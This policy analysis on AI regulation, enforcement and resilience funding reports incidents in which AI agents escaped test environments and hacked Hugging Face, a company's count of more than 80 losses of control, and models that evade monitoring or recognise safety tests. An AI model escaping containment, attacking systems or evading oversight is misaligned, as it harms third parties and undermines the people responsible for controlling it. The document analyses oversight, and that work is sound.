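A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework also has a reason to promise less in it. A promise to "assess the risk and respond appropriately", for example, is very hard to violate. To prevent this, a regulator would need minimum standards for what a framework contains, as well as the power to require companies to have one.

### Checking what developers claim

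Testing and audits address that weakness by letting outsiders check a company's claims. The European Commission's AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate models and demand corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on developers' results, as the German trade publication etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. It will need access to each model, enough computing power to run it, and staff who know what to look for.

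The regulator also has to know which models to test. In November, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the most demanding EU duties depend on developers' own declarations. The letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. Without that capacity, a developer could avoid the strictest rules by understating its training compute.

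Illinois will leave the checking to private auditors, whom each large developer hires once a year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditors' access to information and on publishing the results. But the auditors check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. Suppose a framework promises to test whether a model helps with biological weapons but doesn't mention agents escaping during experiments. A company that runs the promised test could pass the audit with the same weakness that led to the Hugging Face attack.

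Such an audit can still catch a company that promises continuous monitoring but switches it off to save computing time. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the July attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. An auditor who interviewed those researchers in June might have found the gap. Whether OpenAI had to close it would depend on what its framework promised.

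### Finding out about accidents

Incident reporting lets regulators and other developers learn from a failure before somebody repeats it. The regulator needs a definition of an incident that includes near misses, a short reporting deadline, and an independent way to notice when a report is missing.

California defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. Amendments restricted some categories to events that cause harm. In the final text, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether a break-in that injures nobody is reportable could therefore depend on how the agents got out and how the company interprets their behaviour.

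OpenAI told California's attorney general, who was investigating, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The figure is the company's own count, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, but it suggests that an official with legal powers can learn things a company won't volunteer. Outsiders can't tell how many of the cases OpenAI had already reported under SB 53, because that California law exempts those reports from public records requests.

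Voluntary disclosure has been slow. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies have often revealed escapes weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them. The European Commission received earlier notice in at least some cases. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said in late July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before announcing them. Anthropic's Claude models had hacked three companies during security tests. This was days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the companies to report the incidents, though they might have done so anyway.

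### Making developers pay for harm

Liability requires a company to compensate the people it harms. It needs less foresight than the other channels, because the regulator does not have to know which precautions a company should take. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it.

California tried a related approach in November, when it became the first state to sue OpenAI over the cyberattacks. It sued under two laws that apply to any business, one against unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and one against public nuisance. The state wants the court to order safer testing, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

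If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, or about that much every five minutes. A court could instead count, for example, one violation for every customer misled, which would make the penalty far larger. The order for safer testing would still probably matter more than the money. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

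Courts need a victim, a defendant and convincing evidence that one harmed the other. They can handle Hugging Face's losses reasonably well. They are much less useful if a criminal uses an anonymous copy of an open-weight model, and they can't help if nobody is left to sue. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so for the largest disasters even perfect liability gives it too little reason to be careful. Illinois legislators limited the role of lawsuits further by adding an amendment stating that SB 315 gives private citizens no new way to sue, the Daily Herald reports.

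### Keeping a model off the market

The EU's strongest power is to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists this power alongside model evaluations and fines. Losing access to European customers could cost a large developer more than any fine, so the threat may work even if the Commission never carries it out. The threat is fairly credible, since the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law on digital markets.

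To use the power well, the Commission has to recognise a dangerous model before the model does serious damage, and track which version each company is offering. It can order a developer to switch off a model running on the developer's own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so almost all of the protection from open-weight models has to come before release.

A ban on sales may also miss dangers that arise before a model is sold. The agents in the Hugging Face attack escaped while OpenAI was testing them. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers that situation (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). If it doesn't, a company could keep a model away from European customers and still expose European computers to it. SB 53 deals with internal use more directly by requiring plans and assessments for it, but California's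 regulators have no comparable power to recall a model.

### What has changed so far

Developers are publishing more. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced models in 2025. The new laws cannot account for all of this, because SB 53 was not yet in force, most such efforts were still voluntary, and some companies would have updated their documents anyway. The prospect of regulation may have persuaded others. A funder also cannot tell from the number of frameworks how many dangerous experiments a company cancelled or made safer.

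The AI Office's first formal requests for information are more direct evidence of enforcement. It sent them in late August 2026, within a month of getting its powers. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another set asked leading developers about safety and security. *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, from the certification company Nemko Digital, says the questions covered protection against theft by people or by other AI systems, outside evaluators' access to models, and what companies did with those evaluators' recommendations.

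The AI Office's first requests for information may have been less binding than some accounts suggest. Mondaq describes them as legally binding, and the Commission can fine a provider for giving incorrect or misleading information. But Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For certain other AI systems, companies can ignore a simple request and face a fine only if they answer and mislead the Commission.

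In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting. By late November it was asking further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, the problem OpenAI had described in GPT-6 Astra.

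This tells the Commission more than it knew before, but a company can answer every question fully and leave its test environment as weak as it was. The supporters of the November open letter were still urging the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines and removals from the market. Evidence of reduced risk would be, for example, a developer isolating its agents properly because the AI Office demanded it, and then having fewer escapes in a comparable number of tests. OpenAI promised stronger isolation and monitoring after July, but it had just suffered a very public failure, so nobody can say how much of that promise is due to regulation.

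Statistics are unlikely to settle the matter soon. The strictest state duties apply to only a few companies, and most of them sell in every regulated jurisdiction, so there is no obvious comparison group. More reporting can also make safety look worse, because a regulator that asks better questions will hear about more incidents. For the next few years, detailed case studies of what companies changed and why will probably be more informative than statistics.

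### Three kinds of cost

Public enforcement needs lawyers, investigators and technical staff. California's attorney general announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the EU has a panel of 60 independent scientific experts to support the AI Office and national authorities. Illinois will pass its administrative costs on to large developers through fees. That protects the programme from budget cuts, but the companies and eventually their customers pay for it.

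Compliance costs fall on the companies. No developer has yet had to buy an Illinois audit, so any estimate of the cost rests on assumptions. If a developer employed ten compliance staff at $300,000 each and paid $2 million for an audit, it would spend $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company at the state's $500 million revenue threshold and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. The real cost could be several times higher if auditors need extensive access to models and staff, but it would still be small for the largest developers.

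Each new state law should add less cost than the first, because one framework can satisfy much of the shared template. The main exception is the Illinois audit, whose price also affects enforcement. If an audit cost $2 million and the first missed audit led to a single $1 million fine, a company that cared only about money would pay the fine. After that, the audit would be cheaper than the $3 million penalty for later violations.

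The largest cost of regulation may be that useful products arrive late or never, and this cost appears in no budget. Suppose people would get $1 billion of value a month from a new model and a rule delays it by two weeks. They lose about $460 million, over ninety times the developer's assumed compliance bill. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by at least 0.46 percentage points. A rule that holds back dozens of harmless models to catch one dangerous one would have to prevent much more expected harm than a rule that delays a single model.

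The state laws should cause little delay by themselves, because a developer can publish its report on the same day as the model and doesn't need a regulator's approval. The lack of an approval requirement also limits how much risk the laws can remove. An approval system could stop a dangerous release, but it would delay safe ones too, and its value would depend on how well the regulator could distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. A better test could therefore reduce both the risk and the delays to safe releases, which is one reason to fund interpretability research and a regulator together.

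### Objections and replies

Telling dangerous models from safe ones is difficult. Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and safety tests are becoming less reliable as models learn to recognise them. Regulators can reduce this problem by asking about things that are easier to verify, such as whether agents can reach the internet during a test, who watches them, and how often they have escaped. Those questions would have been useful before July, but they help less with a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has noticed. A rule that depends on a precise risk score is therefore still premature.

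Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Before SB 53 passed, legislators cut its highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In Illinois, amendments addressed Anthropic's concerns about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets. The amendments also addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and the group Secure AI, so a company's involvement doesn't prove that it captured the process. Asking developers what an auditor could realistically inspect may improve the law.

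Expensive rules could also protect big companies from small competitors. The $500 million threshold in the state laws largely prevents this, but it also weakens oversight of smaller developers with very capable models. A bigger problem seems to be that auditors who want a developer to hire them again have a reason to be lenient. Illinois could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors to companies or by re-checking a random sample of audits.

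A company would gain little by moving its offices out of a strict state, because the state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users there, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. To escape them, the company would have to give up its customers in that state. Investors have also kept funding AI in California since SB 53 took effect. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, at least three-quarters of the American total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). But half of that was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already in California, and SB 53 is a fairly light law, so the figures are weak evidence of what a much stricter one would do.

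AI investment helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, so the state's politicians now have a financial reason to go easy on AI companies. The attorney general sued OpenAI anyway, which is some evidence that they won't.

Rules can also go out of date quickly. One analysis, cited in Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025), projected that about 30 models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A threshold meant for a few exceptional models could soon cover many ordinary ones, while better training methods could produce dangerous models below it. SB 53 requires a state department to review its definitions every year and recommend changes, but the Legislature has to enact them. The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law. This flexibility is valuable,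 but it also gives companies a permanent reason to lobby the Commission.

### What a foundation can pay for

A foundation can make enforcement more effective by paying for good drafting. California limits loss-of-control reports to cases of death or bodily injury, and that wording may keep the state from learning about most incidents in which a model escapes control. A small team of lawyers and engineers could test draft definitions against past incidents and show legislators which incidents each version would miss. Such a grant needs careful design, because American tax law penalises private foundations that pay for lobbying on particular bills, though it lets them fund nonpartisan analysis.

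Audit standards are another gap, and the Illinois law sets a deadline for filling it. A foundation could pay for a version of the auditing game in which the planted flaws are in a company's safety practices. A volunteer developer would prepare records with known faults, such as a missing test or a monitoring system that had been turned off. Several audit firms would then examine the records without knowing what was wrong. If most firms missed the faults, Illinois would learn this before it relied on their reports. The trial would also show what a competent audit costs.

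Independent monitoring is valuable because companies have disclosed some incidents only after outsiders found them. A monitoring group could compare published frameworks with the law, look for unreported incidents, and send what it finds to regulators. The EU now has complaint and whistleblower tools for this purpose. Some of the funding could pay for lawyers to advise staff who want to use these tools.

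The return on funding a monitoring group depends on what happens after it finds a violation. Suppose a group costing $1 million a year raises the chance that a violation leads to a fine from 10% to 30%. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the expected fine per violation at the EU's highest rate rises from $60 million to $180 million. In California it rises from $100,000 to $300,000. Regulators seldom impose the highest fine, so both ranges overstate the likely fines, but the EU's are still much larger. Better detection alone could therefore change a company's decision in the EU, while in California it would work mainly through lawsuits and publicity.

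By the same reasoning, the hypothetical foundation's grant for a technical unit would do the most good at a regulator that has powers like the AI Office's but too few people who can interpret developers' answers. The foundation should also ask who would otherwise pay. In Illinois, where developers' fees pay for administering the law, a gift for routine administration could lower the fees. The foundation would do better to fund something the fees don't cover, such as testing the auditors.

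## What does institutional resilience achieve, and what does it cost?

Resilience funding pays for making attacks harder to carry out and for limiting the damage once an attacker is inside a hospital's network or a new disease is spreading through a city. Rules for AI developers are little help by then. Public health and computer security services have used most of these resilience measures for years, but there is little evidence of how well they work against harm from AI, and their costs are easier to estimate than their benefits.

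### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

Bengio, Clare and colleagues sort resilience measures by four functions. The table gives an example of each for an outbreak that someone starts with a laboratory-made virus.

| Function | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Make the shock less likely or less severe | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Absorb | Keep essential services going during the shock | Detect the outbreak early and quarantine infected people |
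| Recover | Return to normal afterwards | Keep stocks of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment |
| Adapt | Be less vulnerable next time | Strengthen international biosecurity rules |

A measure can serve more than one function. A stock of protective equipment keeps hospitals open during an outbreak and helps them return to normal afterwards. A gap in one service can waste money spent on another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital with computer backups would have a similar problem if its only oxygen supplier had no backups.

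### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often buy DNA instead of making it. They send a sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule and posts it. Someone planning an attack could try to order parts of a dangerous virus the same way. To prevent this, a supplier can run software that compares every order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA, and refuse the order if the answers aren't convincing.

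AI makes this screening more important. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, AI models now outperform PhD-level experts on some tests related to biological and chemical misuse, and users can consistently bypass the models' safeguards. Screening works whichever model gave the advice, because the attacker still needs the material. But it must keep up with AI tools that can redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original.

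The main documents on AI resilience don't give a price for screening, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose a supplier gets 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and each flag takes an hour of a $100-an-hour expert's time. The checks would cost $100,000 a year for one such supplier and $5 million for fifty. A team of five scientists maintaining a shared database for the fifty suppliers might cost another $1 million. If the team improved the software enough to halve false alarms, it would save the suppliers almost $2.5 million a year, more than twice its own cost.

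Getting every supplier to take part is harder. If 49 of the 50 screen their orders, an attacker who finds the one that doesn't can order from it. The last supplier to join may therefore add more protection than the first ten did, whereas a funder would normally expect returns to fall. A subsidy will attract suppliers that already want to screen, but the last few may join only if a law requires it. Australia had no such law when *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* examined its defences in 2025. A national law would still not cover foreign suppliers, so Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want screening to be global.

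### Detecting an outbreak early

Screening can fail, and some outbreaks will have nothing to do with purchased DNA. An early detection network looks for signs of a new disease before doctors recognise it. One design regularly samples sewage, reads the genetic material in it, and flags any sequence that is rapidly becoming more common. Nobody has to specify the pathogen in advance. Zaremba prioritises this kind of pathogen-agnostic defence because AI could help attackers create many different biological threats.

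Early warning is valuable because infections multiply. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days sooner lets health services start with an eighth as many cases. The benefit depends on acting quickly, and a city that needs two weeks to agree on a quarantine will use up all 12 days before it starts.

Suppose a network takes two samples a week at each of 20 sites, and each sample costs $2,000 to process. Processing would cost about $4.2 million a year, and ten staff at $150,000 each would bring the total to $5.7 million. The hypothetical foundation's $6 million would therefore run the network for one year, after which somebody else would have to pay. If the network cut the damage from a $100 billion outbreak by 10%, it would break even at an annual outbreak probability of about one in 1,800. The biological defences in Shulman and Thornley's proposal for the United States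 would cost about 5,000 times as much a year, so a network like this would be only a small part of a national defence.

In a country that already detects outbreaks well, the next grant should probably go to something other than detection. The Australian case study in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* cites a 2021 international health security index that gave the country 100% for real-time surveillance and reporting, but 61% for its health supply chain, including medical stockpiles. Australia also had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in rich countries. On those figures, medicines and spare hospital capacity look like better purchases than more sampling sites.

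### Repairing software flaws

Software makers regularly find flaws in their products and send out corrections, called patches. A patch protects a hospital only once the hospital has installed it. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who hasn't updated. A large bank can test and install an urgent patch within days, but a small hospital may take longer because it has only two technicians, who also have other duties.

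AI is making it harder to keep software patched. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Suppose a hospital's technicians can install 40 patches a month and used to receive 30. After a 1,000% increase they would receive 330, and their backlog would grow by 290 a month. Few of those flaws are urgent, though. If only 5% of them threaten the hospital, the technicians need to install 16 or 17 patches quickly each month, which they can do if somebody tells them which ones.

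A shared repair team could do that for many hospitals. It would keep a list of each hospital's software, pick out the urgent patches, help install them, and isolate old machines that no longer get updates. Six engineers at $150,000 each and $300,000 of tools would cost $1.2 million a year, or $30,000 per hospital if the team served 40. The foundation's $6 million would pay for five years. If each hospital has a 2% chance a year of an attack that would cost it $20 million, its expected annual loss is $400,000, and the team would pay for itself if it cut that loss by 7.5%. These figures are again assumed, but a hospital could replace them with its own.

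Zaremba expects the OpenAI Foundation to put significant resources into protecting organisations that can't afford modern defences. This is a sensible priority, since big companies already pay for their own.

Funders can pay to find software flaws or to repair them, and AI can help with both. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite a report that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. DARPA, the American defence research agency, is funding tools that translate old code into a programming language that prevents a common type of memory error. But the same detection tools can help attackers, and a published flaw endangers anyone who hasn't installed the patch. If hospitals are already months behind on patches, a grant only for finding more flaws could leave them worse off, so funders should pay for the repair team first.

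Faster patching also raises the risk of installing a faulty update. In July 2024 one from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, causing losses of more than A$1 billion. The repair team should therefore try each patch on a few machines before installing it everywhere, even though this leaves the rest exposed for a little longer.

### How good is the evidence?

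Bengio, Clare and colleagues found little concrete evidence that resilience measures work against harm from AI. The examples they list come from earlier threats that didn't involve AI. Some measures, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are relatively mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. A measure that works in one country may fail in another with a different language, income level or set of institutions.

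Researchers don't know which AI risks are most likely or most serious, so it is hard to choose the right measures. They also lack systematic evaluations of most of the measures governments and companies have already chosen. Research on natural disasters, climate and health suggests that preparation reduces damage and speeds up recovery. That is a reasonable basis for funding offline backups, which work the same way whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. It is a weaker basis for funding a public course on spotting fake videos, because the fakes keep getting better.

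Success is also hard to observe, because a person who gives up on an attack after a supplier asks awkward questions leaves no record. Funders can measure intermediate steps instead. With a supplier's consent, testers could submit disguised orders and count how many the supplier fills. If 80 hospitals want the repair team and it can serve only 40, the foundation could choose the first 40 by lottery and compare how long urgent patches take in the two groups. A fall from 60 days to 20 would be good evidence that the team speeds up repairs, but showing that it prevents successful attacks would take more data.

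The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, has raised the profile of resilience. Its 2025 edition covered three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. As incidents multiplied, the 2026 edition added resilience as a fourth. It calls for faster patching, DNA screening, and shared incident reports like those that rival aircraft makers use to learn from accidents.

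More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part, but did not all agree on how to rank the research goals. The agreement they did reach shows that experts consider resilience important, but not that any particular measure works. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues point out that institutions become more resilient through practice but get few chances to practise, so they want institutions to learn from today's smaller incidents before the risks grow.

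### Measuring a country's capacity

A funder also needs to know where a country is weak. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, by Milan Gandhi and colleagues, proposes assessing this with three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps right after a shock, such as emergency teams and stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term work, including training security staff and protecting critical infrastructure.

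To apply it, an assessor picks a risk, chooses measurable indicators for each group, and collects data from statistics, questionnaires or experts. The result could be a score or a label such as "high readiness". Gandhi and colleagues tried this for Australia, looking at cyberattacks and at chemical and biological attacks, but did not calculate an overall score.

How resilient a country appears depends heavily on the choice of indicator. One international index puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of Australian government entities had the required cybersecurity practices in place in 2024. A national strategy and a well-staffed response centre can raise a country's ranking even if most of its offices neglect basic precautions. The 15% figure is therefore much more useful than the ranking to a funder considering institutional resilience.

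Some of the other indicators are weak. The trial uses Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a stand-in for its supply of cybersecurity professionals, though most programmers don't work in security. An entry on Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents includes a grade of B−, apparently from the AI model Claude.

Gandhi and colleagues call their choice of indicators illustrative. They had no ideal level of resilience to compare Australia with and no matching data from other countries, so they couldn't say whether its preparations were adequate. Nobody has shown how much weight each indicator deserves, or that countries with better scores suffer less when something goes wrong. Testing whether they do would mean scoring several countries in advance and comparing their losses after similar shocks. The trial also left out loss of control over AI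 because the definitions needed to assess it were not developed enough.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to companies and tried it on 21 public documents from Microsoft. The documents were strongest on measures that also help sell products, such as security tools and ways to verify an AI agent's identity. They were weaker on promises that could cost the company money, including emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed and public reports of incidents. The exercise measures what Microsoft says it does, and its link to actual incidents is untested. Simons and colleagues suggest comparing companies' results with incident databases. Funding that comparison would be useful and fairly cheap.

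### The argument for adapting

Bernardi and colleagues argued in 2024 that society can't rely only on controlling which AI systems people build and use, because the cost of building them keeps falling. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. A rule aimed at a fixed level of capability would therefore have to cover more and more people, eventually including private individuals. It would also block good uses along with bad ones. A model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to students and vaccine scientists as well as to terrorists.

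Bernardi and colleagues recommend three kinds of measure: avoidance, defence and remedy. Against deceptive emails, a company could make its staff's contact details harder to find, train them to recognise suspicious messages, and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief can't trust what he steals. They define resilience as the capacity to keep identifying new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. On that definition, a funder should pay for people who can repeat the process, since equipment bought for one threat may not suit the next.

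The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as earlier technologies did. They think regulators can't identify most of its risks before release, and that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis because there are no comparable past events. They would therefore choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

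Narayanan and Kapoor consider most resilience measures "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. They are more cautious about promoting openly available models and competition between AI companies. They think these policies would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but admit that the same policies could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would still pursue them carefully and be ready to change course.

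Their objection to probabilities also applies to expected-loss calculations, though to some more than others. The repair team's break-even point depends on how often hospitals suffer cyberattacks and what the attacks cost, both of which insurers and hospitals can estimate from past cases. The calculation for the sampling network involves more guesswork, and there are no past cases of AI-caused extinction from which to estimate its probability.

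*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that slow early effects don't prove AI will develop like earlier inventions. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason. If AI is unusually dangerous, falling behind on defence is an even bigger mistake. A funder can therefore support the repair team without deciding which view of AI is correct.

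### When there is no recovery

Resilience is worth much less if the worst outcome is permanent. Bernardi and colleagues recognise that some harms could become irreversible if society fails to respond in time. If 80% of a funder's expected loss comes from catastrophes that allow no recovery, a programme that halves the damage from every other disaster reduces the total expected loss by only 10%. Measures that resist a shock can still help. For example, DNA screening might stop a pandemic before it starts.

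Opinions differ on how prepared the world is. In slides that share the paper's title, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". Bengio, Clare and colleagues are less reassuring about biological threats, citing a study which found that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

### Who will pay?

The benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each beneficiary has little reason to pay for it. Suppose the $5.7 million sampling network saves ten countries $2 million each in expected losses every year. The network is worth three and a half times its cost, but no country would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the other nine pay.

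Current spending fits this pattern. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list a $2 million resilience fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and a British programme of grants worth up to £4 million. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The list omits some government spending on hospitals, pandemics and cybersecurity, so it understates total spending on resilience, but it suggests that work aimed specifically at AI depends on a few public bodies, companies and donors.

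Governments can change the incentives with tax credits, or by promising to buy a product such as a vaccine if somebody develops it. Insurers can offer lower premiums to hospitals that keep offline backups. A foundation could pay for the first year of the sampling network on condition that the ten countries sign an agreement to share the later costs. Without that agreement, a successful pilot might close just as it became useful.

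### Could preparation excuse carelessness?

Simons and colleagues object that talk of resilience can make harm from AI seem inevitable and leave everyone else to deal with it. They found an example in Microsoft's guidance on recommended uses, which moves responsibility for safe deployment to customers.

The danger that resilience will discourage precautions depends on who pays for it. Suppose a developer could spend $4 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by half a percentage point. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents $5 million of expected loss. If public spending on resilience then halves the damage from such an accident, the precaution prevents only $2.5 million, and even a developer that had to pay for all the harm would skip it. The developer would save $4 million while taxpayers paid for the resilience.

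This is a reason to charge developers for part of the cost, but not to leave hospitals undefended, because most of the attackers hospitals face would not be deterred by a victim's lack of defences. Public funders could also avoid paying for precautions that only one company needs, and refuse to accept preparedness as an excuse for a company that ignored obvious risks.

### Two incidents in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July partly tested how quickly an institution can stop an intruder. It lasted two and a half days, according to California. The best place to stop the agents was inside OpenAI, where closer monitoring might have caught them. At Hugging Face, better alarms and a network divided into sections could have shortened the intrusion or limited what the agents reached. If an alarm had led staff to shut them out after six hours, the intrusion would have been 90% shorter. The loss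 might have fallen by less than that, because an intruder may reach the most valuable material first.

Philanthropic money would probably have made little difference to either company, since both can pay for their own security. It could do more for organisations that rely on Hugging Face and have no security staff. After such an attack, a small hospital that uses a model from the site needs to know whether anyone has tampered with that model, and the shared repair team could check once for all 40 hospitals.

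Digital identities for AI agents might also help a victim find out whom to contact. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report growing agreement on how to provide them, but uneven compliance. An agent that has escaped its test environment can't be relied on to identify itself, so digital identities would work better for ordinary mistakes than for break-ins.

The other case exposed a failure to pass on information. It involved access on 18 June to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, 12 weeks later. In that time it could not warn patients, check its other systems for the same weakness or ask other countries whether they had seen anything similar.

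Monitoring the portal's records would shorten the time until somebody notices the access, and a duty to report would shorten the time until that person tells the government. If monitoring had revealed the access within a week and somebody had told the government within another three days, the government would have learned of it 74 days sooner. Earlier notice would not recover any records an intruder had already copied, but it would give patients more time to watch for fraud.

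Money for monitoring and for clear instructions on whom to tell would probably have been more useful to Australia than a new hotline. The country already had a 24-hour national response centre and a system for sharing threat information with companies. However, Gandhi and colleagues found no documented use of AI incident databases by its government, and most government entities fell short on basic security.

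The hypothetical foundation could build this into the hospitals' emergency drill. A tester would enter a practice copy of the patient portal without warning the staff, then record how long they took to notice and how much longer the health ministry took to be told. If the hospital noticed within a day but the ministry heard three weeks later, the next instalment should go to fixing the reporting procedure before buying more security software.

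## What do political limits allow, and are small steps enough?

A hospital can install offline backups as soon as somebody pays for them, but a bill reduces no risk until a legislature passes it. It also stops working if a court strikes it down or legislators later weaken it. A funder should therefore estimate

expected value = value in force × chance of adoption × chance of survival

Suppose a strong bill would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, and a weak one would only require them to report accidents. All the figures below are invented.

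| | Strong bill | Weak bill |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented each year while in force | $300 million | $50 million |
| Chance of passing | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of surviving | 50% | 80% |
| Expected loss prevented each year | $7.5 million | $24 million |
| Rise in the chance of passing from $1 million of policy work | 3 points | 5 points |
| Expected loss prevented each year by that $1 million | $4.5 million | $2 million |

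A legislator who can bring only one bill to a vote should choose the weak one, because its expected value is three times as high. A funder might still do more good by working on the strong bill, because the weak one would probably pass anyway. This assumes that the money would raise the strong bill's chance of passing by 3 percentage points. If the increase were less than about 1.3 points, the weak bill would be the better choice for the funder too, and nobody can measure political odds precisely enough to distinguish those two cases.

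Utah's HB 286 would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote and plans to bring the bill back, so money spent on drafting it may not have been wasted.

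Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. The governor had doubted the original law since he signed it, so the lawsuits may not be the main reason it was replaced.

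### Washington against the states

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws with federal law, a step known as preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Trump administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal policy overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. The courts haven't decided yet,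 and a state that can't afford a long lawsuit may back down before they do.

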